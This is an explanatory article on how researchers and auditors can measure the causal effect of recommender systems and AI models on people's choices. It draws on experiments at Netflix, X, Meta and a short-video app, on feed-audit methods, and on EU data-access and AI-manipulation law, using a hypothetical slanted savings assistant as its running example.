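The effect of a recommendation is difficult to separate from a viewer's existing tastes because Netflix recommends titles to the people who are most likely to want them. But Netflix also makes some recommendations at random to gather data, and the researchers rely on this randomness. They assume that after they account for all the data the system has about a viewer, the remaining variation in her recommendations is unrelated to her tastes.

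To check the model, the researchers ran a randomized experiment with eight groups of about a million people each, again for five weeks. In each group, Netflix showed more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, in place of randomly chosen titles from outside it. The researchers then measured what people did instead of watching the titles that were shown less often. If those titles lost 100 viewings, a particular drama gained 20, and 50 people watched nothing instead, the "diversion ratio" would be 20% for the drama and 50% for watching nothing. The model's predicted ratios had a correlation of 0.86 with those measured in the experiment.

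The design measures very well how recommendations change choices, because Netflix assigned the groups at random and made them large enough to detect very small shifts. Using the model, Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that viewing would fall by 16% if Netflix recommended titles at random. Carroll and colleagues use the same comparison and call it natural, but Zielnicki and colleagues use it to measure how much people watch rather than how their preferences change.

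A viewer who is recommended a title is much more likely to watch it than the average viewer who isn't. Using the model, Zielnicki and colleagues attribute 51% of that gap to Netflix having picked people who were more likely to watch the title anyway. They attribute another 7% to the effect a recommendation would have on an average viewer, and the remaining 42% to its additional effect on the people Netflix picked. Simply comparing the two groups would therefore make recommendations seem about twice as powerful as they are.

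None of this establishes a preference shift. During the experiment, the groups saw different home pages, so people in the film group could have watched more films just because their pages showed more of them. The "preferences" in the model summarize what someone has watched, which helps predict what she will watch next. The researchers checked those predictions against people's choices and had no separate record of what people wanted.

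Netflix could get closer to measuring a preference shift by giving every group the same home page after the five weeks. If people from the film group still watched more films than the others, something about them would have changed, though they might only have learned which films Netflix had. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to say exactly how much the recommendations are worth to viewers, because their model doesn't separate the reasons a recommendation might work.

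### Seven weeks on X

Researchers can ask people the same survey questions regardless of what their feeds contained. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) combined a survey with a randomized experiment on X in the summer of 2023.

At the time, X let its users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts a person followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered posts, hid some, and added others from accounts the person didn't follow. The researchers, who worked independently of X, randomly assigned American users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey had 4,965 participants, about 85% of whom said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

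The researchers could separately measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed and the effect of switching it off for the 3,759 who had been using the algorithmic feed.

| Survey answer | Stayed chronological | Algorithm switched on | Effect of switching on (95% range) | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
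| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities (average score) | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 points (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 points (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |

Switching the algorithm on made people's views more conservative, but switching it off had no significant effect on those views. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

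The question about priorities, which covered issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, comes closest to measuring what people want. The other questions measure opinions about current events. All the answers may partly reflect what participants had just been reading, since they were still on their assigned feeds when they took the final survey. Someone who had seen ten posts about immigration that morning might rank it higher for a day and then return to her earlier view.

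The effects may also be smaller than they appear. With about 600 people in each group, a difference on the Trump question was significant only if it reached 4.7 points, so a significant result was likely to exaggerate any true effect smaller than that. The whole pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, though. When the researchers combined all the questions about policy and current events into one score, switching the algorithm on raised it by 0.12 standard deviations (p = 0.004).

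### Why switching off didn't undo it

Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm has a lasting effect because it introduces people to accounts that they go on to follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each version of their feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feeds and 14.6% of the chronological ones. The algorithmic feeds also had more posts from political activists (27.3%, compared with 21.5% in the chronological feeds) and fewer from news organisations (11.3%, compared with 26.7%).

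People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. People who switched it off kept following the accounts they already had, so their new chronological feeds were full of posts from accounts that the algorithm may have helped them find.

If this is right, switching the algorithm off doesn't make a user who she would have been without it, because it has helped her change the options she chooses from, and she keeps the new ones. An auditor who only measured what happened when the algorithm was removed would find no effect, and might wrongly conclude that it had never had one.

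The evidence for the asymmetry is weaker on some questions than on others. If the two switches had equal and opposite effects, switching off would have lowered the Trump answer by 5.5 points, but the actual drop was 1.0. That 4.5-point gap has a margin of error of about 5.4, so chance could explain it. On the combined score, the corresponding gap is 0.14 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.10, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

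The two experiments also involved different kinds of people. The algorithmic feed was the default, so anyone on the chronological feed had chosen it. These users were slightly older, more often had a degree, and used X more. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and still found the asymmetry, but they can't rule out unmeasured differences, such as a stronger desire for control. Perhaps the algorithm has the most effect on people who would normally avoid it.

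### Meta's null results

During the 2020 American election, academics and Meta researchers replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that these users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Yet after three months, their political knowledge, polarisation and other key attitudes had not changed significantly.

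This is consistent with the findings from X. Guess and colleagues took an algorithm away from people who had been using it, and on X that had no significant effect on attitudes either. Both results make sense if people keep following the accounts that an algorithm led them to. Experiments in which people leave a platform would then be more likely to find political effects, because leaving removes those accounts too. Gauthier and colleagues mention that people who gave up Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. A similar experiment in 2020 seemed to reduce votes for Trump, though the result did not meet the threshold its researchers had set in advance.

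*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises other explanations from the researchers who ran the Meta experiment. Three months may have been too short. Participants with chronological feeds also read posts from friends who still had the algorithm, so the algorithm could reach them indirectly.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the study didn't account for emergency changes Facebook made to its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The comparison group therefore had an unusual version of the algorithm for part of the experiment, and p0 might have been different in an ordinary month.

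Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) describes another experiment from the same project in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). For three months, half of nearly 16,000 participants saw about 70% less content from sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught posting falsehoods. The researchers tracked ten outcomes on each platform, including belief in false claims, and found no change in any of them.

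But on Facebook, the change removed only about three of the 250 posts that a participant saw each day. Untrustworthy sources provided just 1.1% of what the median user saw, while the most exposed 2.5% of users got about 60% of their political and social content from such sources' pages and groups. If participants resembled other users, at most about 200 people in each half of the experiment were that heavily exposed. Comparing 200 people with 200 others can reliably detect only shifts of about 14 percentage points or more from a baseline of 50%. The researchers analyzed the heaviest consumers separately and detected no effect, but UTS notes that these estimates were less precise.

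Switching a whole algorithm on or off also changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. Facebook's chronological feed, for example, contained less incivility but more political content. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* by changing the ranking of only one kind of post. During the 2024 presidential campaign, they used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved those posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people. After ten days, people who had seen more of these posts felt colder towards the opposing party. Neither Meta's experiment nor the one by Gauthier and colleagues had found an effect on such feelings, although both lasted much longer.

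### How many people X's algorithm may have moved

The experiment on X measured an average effect, so it leaves a wide range for the number of individuals whose views the algorithm changed. On the Trump question, p0 was 19.6% and p1 was 25.2%. Suppose a participant had the algorithm switched on and called the investigations unacceptable. The limits on the probability of necessity from the earlier section put the chance that she would have answered differently with the chronological feed at a minimum of

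(25.2 − 19.6) / 25.2 = 22%

and it could be as high as 100%. If the algorithm pushed nobody in the opposite direction, it is exactly 22%. The 22% is itself uncertain, because the average effect could be as small as 0.8 points, which would reduce the minimum to about 3% or 4%. Her relative risk is 1.3, well short of the doubling that some courts have looked for.

For at least 5.6% of all participants, or about one in 18, the answer depended on the feed. In theory the share could be as high as 45%, if everyone who called the investigations unacceptable with one feed would have answered differently with the other.

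The accounts a participant follows provide a little evidence about whether the algorithm affected her own views. If she started following a conservative activist soon after the algorithm showed her one of his posts, it is somewhat more likely that it did. Even if she followed nobody new, the algorithm may have affected her views, because its feed also contains posts from accounts that people don't follow.

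## What counterfactual data would an auditor need?

The researchers who studied Netflix and X could estimate effects because some people had randomly received a different home page or feed. An auditor investigating the savings assistant a year after its launch may find that the developer gave the slanted version to almost everyone. The company's ordinary records show what users did with that version, but the auditor also needs evidence of what they would have done with an unslanted one.

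### Totals and trends

Suppose the developer switched on the slant on 1 January. In December 50% of users picked account A, and in January 55% did, so the slant seems to have added 5 points. But the bank that offers A also raised its interest rate in January. A small group of users happened to keep the even assistant, and more of them picked A too:

| Users' assistant | December | January | Change |
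|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted from 1 January | 50% | 55% | +5 points |
| Even throughout | 50% | 53% | +3 points |

If the two groups are alike, the slant added 2 points and the interest rate added 3. A trend can also hide an effect. If a rival's promotion would have cut A's share to 48% and the slant brought it back to 50%, the auditor would see no change.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe a case where a trend would have been hard to interpret. One of China's largest short-video apps wanted people to watch less in the middle of the night. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., it gave a small boost in some users' feeds to videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. Those users spent 14.75% more time on the app at night than the comparison group, and 2.18% more overall.

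That week included China's May Day holiday, when many people can sleep late, but the comparison group had the same holiday. If the app had instead compared the campaign only with the week before, nobody could have told whether the holiday or the videos kept people up.

### A holdout from the start

A holdout is a group of users from whom a platform withholds a system or feature so that it can compare them with other users. The developer of the savings assistant could have kept a random 1% of users on the even version from launch day. With 100 million users, that would be a million people, plenty to detect a 2-point shift.

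The holdout has to begin before the influence does. If the developer removes the slant for some users only after a year, those users may still think of A as the safe account, and the comparison could miss the effect. This seems to have happened when the feed algorithm on X was switched off.

People in the holdout must also stay unexposed, which is difficult if the content is available to everyone. In the sleep campaign, 2.3% of the comparison group saw a reminder anyway. Only 18.5% of the boosted group saw one, because the boost only made a reminder more likely to appear and many people never opened the app at night.

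Luo and colleagues compared the two groups as the app had assigned them, not by who saw a reminder, since the people who saw one were mostly those awake at 3 a.m. They then divided the difference by the 16-point gap in exposure to estimate the effect on people who saw a reminder only because of the boost. By this estimate, one video of under 30 seconds raised those people's night-time use by 93%. That is a very large effect, and the estimate depends on assuming that the boost affected people only through the reminder.

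The researchers also treated each day of each person's use as a separate observation, although someone who stays up on Monday will often stay up on Tuesday. But even if eight days of one person's records contained no more information than one day, the margins of error would be less than three times as wide, and the effect on night-time use would still be far from zero.

### Measurements from before exposure

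Measurements from before the experiment show whether the groups were alike to begin with. In the week before the sleep campaign, the two groups used the app nearly the same amount on average, both overall and at night. If the boosted group had already been staying up later, the auditor would have had reason to suspect a fault in the random assignment.

Earlier records also prevent mistakes about people who leave. Suppose 10,000 users start with each assistant, and 5,000 of those with the even one pick A. The slanted one changes nobody's preference, but its praise for A annoys 400 people who want B, and they close the app without choosing. Of the 9,600 who remain, 5,000 pick A, or 52%. An auditor with records of only completed choices will find a 2-point shift towards A. With a list of everyone who started, the auditor can see that 5,000 out of 10,000 picked A in both groups.

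The auditor also needs records from before the intervention to define subgroups. Luo and colleagues checked people who never opened the app at night, since the boost could not have reached them, and found no effect on their use of the app. They first defined this group by behaviour during the campaign, but the campaign itself could have changed who stayed up. They repeated the check using behaviour before the campaign and got similar results.

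An auditor would need data from before a user's first exposure to the slanted assistant, because a year of using it may already have changed which account the user leans towards.

### Logs of what people saw

The video app kept separate records of what it recommended and what people played. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games made up about 4.1% of the boosted group's recommendations, compared with 3.9% for the comparison group. Games' share of the videos that group played rose by a similar proportion. An auditor who saw only the viewing records could have mistaken the effect of the changed recommendations for a change in people's preferences.

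People in the boosted group also became more likely to watch the app's recommendations in almost every category. Luo and colleagues think the app had learned to choose better videos within each category, but they can't fully rule out from the logs that people had grown fonder of the app.

A log is more useful if it also records what the system might have shown instead. Many AI systems choose or write their output partly at random, and *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* explains how to turn this randomness into small experiments. For each user, the company would log one item the system could have shown but didn't, and how probable that item was relative to the one shown.

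Suppose the savings assistant praises A more often when a user's questions suggest that she already likes A. Half of users lean towards each account:

| | Users who lean towards A | Users who lean towards B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that praise A | 80% | 20% |
| Pick A after a plain reply | 90% | 10% |
| Pick A after a praising reply | 91% | 11% |

The praise raises everyone's chance of picking A by 1 point. But 80% of the group that sees praise already leans towards A, so 75% of that group picks A, compared with 26% of the group that sees a plain reply. An auditor who compared the two groups would conclude that praise adds 49 points.

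Now suppose the assistant writes two replies for each user, flips a coin to decide which to show, and logs both. The auditor keeps only the users for whom exactly one reply praised A. Among them, the coin flip alone determined who saw the praise, so the users who saw it have the same mix of leanings as those who didn't. Of those who saw it, 51% pick A, compared with 50% of those who didn't. The auditor gets the right answer, 1 percentage point, without knowing anyone's leanings. Adjusting for users' characteristics would have required a record of those leanings.

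The auditor leaves out users whose two replies were both praising or both plain, 68% of users in this example, because the coin made no difference to whether they saw praise. The result is therefore an average for users whose two replies differed. It doesn't cover users whom the assistant always steers towards A, who may be the ones the developer most wanted to reach. If the developer has told the assistant to praise A in every reply, no user has a differing pair and the method can't measure the effect of the praise at all.

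It also measures the effect of replies that praise, as the assistant writes them. If these replies tend to be longer and more confident than the plain ones, the 1-point effect includes the effects of length and confidence. A company deciding whether to show such replies more often needs to know this combined effect, but a psychologist who wanted to isolate the effect of praise would need a different experiment.

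The two replies don't have to be equally likely. If the system shows the praising reply three times in four, the auditor counts each person who saw it 1/0.75 = 1.33 times, and each person who saw the plain reply 1/0.25 = 4 times. Both groups then represent the same population. This works poorly when one reply is very unlikely, because someone who received a reply with a 1% probability would count 100 times, and a handful of such people could determine the result. The paper recommends leaving out users for whom the system almost always does the same thing, which narrows the population again.

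### Outcomes outside the platform

A platform usually records only what people do on it. A user might accept the assistant's suggestion of A and later open account B at a branch, or ignore the suggestion and open A on the bank's website a week later. If the slant mostly moves people from the website to the assistant, the assistant's records will show many extra picks of A even though the bank gains few customers. To detect this, the auditor needs the bank's records for both groups, including the people who picked nothing in the assistant.

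The sleep campaign had the same gap. It was meant to protect people's sleep, but nobody measured sleep. Perhaps people who watched more videos on this app at 3 a.m. watched fewer on another and went to bed no later than before. Luo and colleagues leave the effects on well-being to future studies that combine experiments with surveys.

### When one group affects the other

Luo and colleagues propose an explanation for why a campaign asking people to go to bed increased their night-time use of the app. The app had rarely shown celebrity videos to some users, so it had little evidence that they would enjoy them. The campaign's boost to these videos created that evidence, and the app went on recommending related videos after the campaign ended. Night-time use in the boosted group remained about 4% to 7% higher over the next eight weeks. Recommendations increased most for categories that had often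 appeared in the same feeds as celebrity videos, while time spent on live streams, which the boosted feed didn't control, stayed the same. These results fit their explanation well, although they couldn't observe the algorithm's learning directly.

An influence can therefore outlast the instruction that caused it. If the savings assistant learns from its users' choices, it might still favour A after the developer deletes the instruction to do so, and an auditor who read its instructions would find no sign of the slant.

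Learning can also spoil the comparison. Suppose the slant adds 2 points directly, and the assistant also learns from everyone's choices and recommends A more to all users, including those with the even version. This adds up to 2 more points, depending on how many people have the slanted version:

| Share of users with the slanted assistant | Pick A with the even assistant | Pick A with the slanted assistant | Difference |
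|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | – | – |
| 10% | 50.2% | 52.2% | 2 points |
| 50% | 51% | 53% | 2 points |
| Everyone | – | 54% | – |

Giving everyone the slanted assistant raises A's share from 50% to 54%, but every experiment in the table finds an effect of only 2 points because the comparison group no longer shows what would happen without the slant. Luo and colleagues say their comparison group may have inherited some of what the app learned in this way, and they call their estimates lower bounds. They expect the problem to be small because only 10% of users were eligible for the boost.

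Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, call this kind of error algorithm adaptation bias: the gap between the effect an experiment measures while most people still have the old system and the effect of giving everyone the new one. One cause is shared learning. Another is that people who make videos or games won't redesign them for a new system that few users have. Zheng and Zhao, who work at the games platform Roblox, report that a new thumbnail design had no significant effect in tests but seemed to improve results after launch. They give no figures, and the improvement could also be an ordinary trend.

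They suggest raising the new system's share to 50% and checking whether the measured effect grows. In the table above, the effect doesn't grow, because both groups gain equally from the learning. An auditor would have to notice that the even group itself had moved from 50% to 51% and rule out other reasons for the change. They also suggest a more thorough remedy, training a separate copy of the system on each group's data, but warn that this can be prohibitively expensive.

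Groups that affect each other can also make an influence look bigger than it is. Suppose the bank can open only 1,000 new A accounts, and 2,000 users would fill them all without the slant. If the slanted half of users takes 510 and the other half takes 490, the measured effect is 2 points, even though the slant hasn't brought the bank any extra customers.

On social media, the auditor may not know which accounts belong to people. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) proposes a way to estimate an intervention's effect on humans when some accounts are AI systems posing as people. Software first estimates the probability that each account is human. The auditor then compares the intervention's effect across groups with different expected shares of humans. If the effect is 4 points in a group that is half human and 2.4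 points in one that is 90% human, extending a straight line through these results to 100% gives an estimate of 2 points for humans alone.

The full method also models how accounts influence one another over time. It recovered the right answer on a simulated platform, where language models played both the humans and the AI accounts. On a real platform, it would depend on accurate probabilities. It would also depend on assumptions about how influence spreads, and the auditor could only partly check those assumptions.

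### Rerunning the AI but not the person

The auditor can rerun the savings assistant with and without the developer's instructions to see how the instructions change its replies to a user. He can't see how those replies change her choice, because he can't rerun her decision.

The auditor can separately measure how the instructions change the replies and how the replies change people's choices, then combine the results. Suppose the instructions raise the share of replies praising A from 30% to 70% in the reruns, and a praising reply raises the share of people choosing A by 5 points in an experiment. The instructions should then raise that share by about 0.4 × 5 = 2 points. This assumes that the instructions change nothing else that matters in the replies, and that the people in the experiment respond like the assistant's real users. A thousand more reruns would make the 40-point estimate more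 precise but wouldn't improve the 5-point estimate.

Reruns can also replace a missing log of probabilities. If a user saw a reply praising A, the auditor can rerun the assistant on her saved question until it has praised A five times. If that takes 20 runs, he gives her a weight of 20 / 5 = 4. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* proves that this procedure gives the right weight on average, whereas a fixed number of reruns gives weights that are slightly too large.

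The auditor must rerun the same system that users had, with the same model, instructions and settings. He can check this by comparing the reruns with the original replies. Among users for whom 30% of reruns praise A, about 30% should have seen praise for A at the time. According to the paper, AI companies have kept most older language models available but withdrawn some, and recommender systems often change too quickly to be rerun later.

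Long conversations are harder to repeat. If the rerun gives a different first reply, the user's second message no longer fits, because she wrote it in answer to the original reply. The auditor can use another AI model to play the user, but he then learns how that model responds rather than how she would have.

### Audits that compare feeds instead of people

Some audits avoid the problem of rerunning people by examining only what the system shows them. Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, propose one for rules of the form "the algorithm should behave similarly for these two users". For example, a rule might require that left-leaning and right-leaning users see similar medical advice about COVID-19. The auditor has to be able to run the algorithm, but he needs neither its code nor any real person's data:

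1. He invents two users who differ only in the way the rule mentions, and has the algorithm produce a feed for each.
2. From each feed, he estimates the mix of content that the algorithm was drawing on.
3. He calculates how far apart the two estimates are, taking into account how precisely a feed of that length can reveal the mix.
4. If the distance is above a threshold, the pair fails.

In the simplest case, each post either favours account A or doesn't. If the shares that favour A in the two feeds are *p* and *p′*, and each feed has *m* posts, then with a 5% false-alarm rate the pair fails when

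(*p* − *p′*)² / [*p*(1 − *p*)] ≥ 7.68 / *m*

If half of the first feed's posts favour A and each feed has 100 posts, the pair fails the test when the feeds' shares of posts favouring A differ by about 14 percentage points. With 10,000 posts per feed, a difference of about 1.4 points is enough. This is the usual test for a difference between two groups, applied to posts instead of people.

Cen and Shah prove that, as feeds grow longer, an algorithm that treats both users alike will fail the audit no more often than the chosen false-alarm rate. When a single number describes the mix, as here, the audit also becomes as good at catching violations as any test that is likelier to raise an alarm when there is a violation than when there isn't.

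Cen and Shah draw conclusions about users' choices from their feeds alone. The platform's information about a user can affect her decisions only through the feed she sees. If no one can tell from the feeds which of the two users they were for, no one can tell from the resulting decisions either. Cen and Shah describe the audit as protecting the "most gullible user", an imaginary person who is swayed by every word of her feed. Someone who skims the headlines or has already made up her mind would be less affected.

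The proof assumes that the algorithm draws each post independently from a fixed mix, that the mix belongs to a standard family of statistical distributions, and that feeds are long. The auditor also has to choose which features of a post to measure. If the algorithm moved the posts about A to the top of one feed without changing their number, the test above would not detect the change.

### What a pass or a fail proves

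Two feeds can pass the audit even if they would lead the same person to choose very differently. Suppose two users each see 100 posts, and each post has a 50% chance of favouring A in one feed and a 60% chance in the other. The pair will pass about seven times in ten. A person who picks A whenever more than 55 of her 100 posts favour it would pick A about 14% of the time with the first feed and 82% with the second. The audit limits how confidently someone could work out from her decisions which feed she had, and a large change in her behaviour can stay within that limit.

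Smaller shifts are even easier to miss. One user's choice gives almost no evidence of a 2-point shift, so an algorithm could shift choices by that much across the whole population and still meet Cen and Shah's standard.

A platform could also pass by making its feeds more varied. Suppose each post has a score for how strongly it favours A, and the average score differs by 0.2 between the two feeds. With 100 posts per feed, the pair fails if the scores within each feed have a standard deviation of 0.5 but passes if it is 1, even though the average difference is still 0.2. Cen and Shah welcome this incentive to vary feeds, because a right-leaning user would then also see some medical advice from left-leaning outlets.

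A slant that applies equally to everyone would also pass this test. If the savings assistant praised A to every user, the two imaginary users would receive similar replies. To detect the slant, the auditor has to compare the assistant with another system.

Huleihel and Refael (2024), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, develop such a comparison, an idea they credit to an early version of Cen and Shah's paper. The platform gives the auditor each user's real feed and a reference feed, which is what she would have seen if the platform had served only her interests. For each user, the auditor compares what kind of post tends to follow each kind of post in the two feeds and finds the largest difference. He then averages these differences over all users. Because he follows the feeds over time, a platform can't pass the audit by behaving well on a single day.

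A slant towards A for some users and towards B for others can cancel out in an average effect on choices, but not in an average difference between feeds, because those differences can't be negative. A strong slant that reached only 1% of users would still barely change the average difference. Cen and Shah's audit could catch it if the auditor happened to invent the right pair of users. Huleihel and Refael object that the most gullible user may be unrealistically gullible, which would cause too many false alarms.

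Their audit clears a platform if the average difference is at most ε₁ and raises an alarm if it is at least ε₂. It makes no promise about values in between. In the simpler version, where posts don't depend on earlier ones, the number of posts the auditor needs from each feed of each user grows in proportion to

√[*n* / (ε₂⁴ δ*U*)] + *n*ε₁² / ε₂⁴ + *n*ε₁ / ε₂² + *n*^(2/3) / (*U*ε₂^(4/3))

where *n* is the number of kinds of post, *U* is the number of users and δ is the chance of error the auditor accepts. If he halves both ε₁ and ε₂, he needs up to four times as many posts. Adding users shrinks the first and last terms but not the middle two. Unless he sets ε₁ to zero, and so tolerates no difference at all, he has to watch every user for a long time however many users he has. In the full version, he also has to wait until every kind of post has appeared often enough, so the rarest kind can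 determine how long the audit takes. The formula leaves out a constant, so he can't use it to calculate an actual number of days.

The auditor also needs the reference feeds, which Huleihel and Refael acknowledge may be hard to get. Someone has to decide what serving only a user's interests would mean, and a platform that creates its own reference feeds can make its real feeds look better.

If the assumptions hold, a failure in either audit is evidence that the feeds differ by more than the rule allows. It doesn't prove that anyone chose differently, since people may have ignored the posts that differed. If the auditor tests many pairs, some will fail by chance, so Cen and Shah let the auditor fail the platform only when the share of failing pairs exceeds a limit.

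### What European law makes available

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers request data from online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It would not cover a savings assistant in a bank's own app.

Researchers can ask for public data, such as posts and view counts, directly from the platform. To get internal data, they apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. Their project must help people understand systemic risks in the EU, such as risks to elections or public health, or assess what platforms do about them. The Commission's detailed rules for these requests took effect on 29 October 2025. Examples in the rules of data that researchers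 might request include individuals' histories of what they saw, data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, which are randomised comparisons of two versions.

| Data the auditor needs | What Article 40 could supply |
|---|---|
| A holdout | Results from past experiments, if the platform ran them |
| Measurements from before exposure | Earlier activity on the platform, if the platform kept it |
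| Logs of what people saw | Individual histories |
| Probabilities of showing each item | Only what the platform recorded |
| Outcomes outside the platform | Usually nothing |

A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. Article 40 gives researchers access to data but doesn't oblige a platform to run a new experiment. Article 38 may help researchers run their own, because it requires very large platforms to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling the user. People who choose this version would be a poor comparison group, but researchers could pay volunteers to use a randomly assigned version, as Gauthier and colleagues did with the two feeds on X.

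Early enforcement concerned public data. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to obtain such data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access. The Commission can also order a very large platform to give it access to databases and algorithms. In January 2025 it told X to preserve documents about future changes to its recommender system and asked for access to some of X's technical interfaces. Such access could let a regulator rerun a system or compare its feeds.

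Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, covers a savings assistant of any size. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of "materially distorting" people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes them to take one they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

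The words "would not otherwise have taken" describe a counterfactual, and a regulator who had to prove it for one named user would face all the difficulties of the probability of necessity. But the ban also covers distorting the behaviour of "a group of persons". On a natural reading, a randomized experiment could supply the counterfactual part of the proof for a group. For the savings assistant, it would show that the slant changed at least 2% of the group's choices, assuming each person has a definite choice with each version.

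The Act doesn't define how large a shift must be to count as material. The regulator would also have to prove that the technique was manipulative or deceptive and that the harm was significant, and the experiment's percentages don't establish either. The Act's introduction adds that common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

Article 5 gives outside researchers no right to data, and neither law requires a company to keep a holdout. A regulator who wants to know p0 may therefore have to recruit people and run the experiment.
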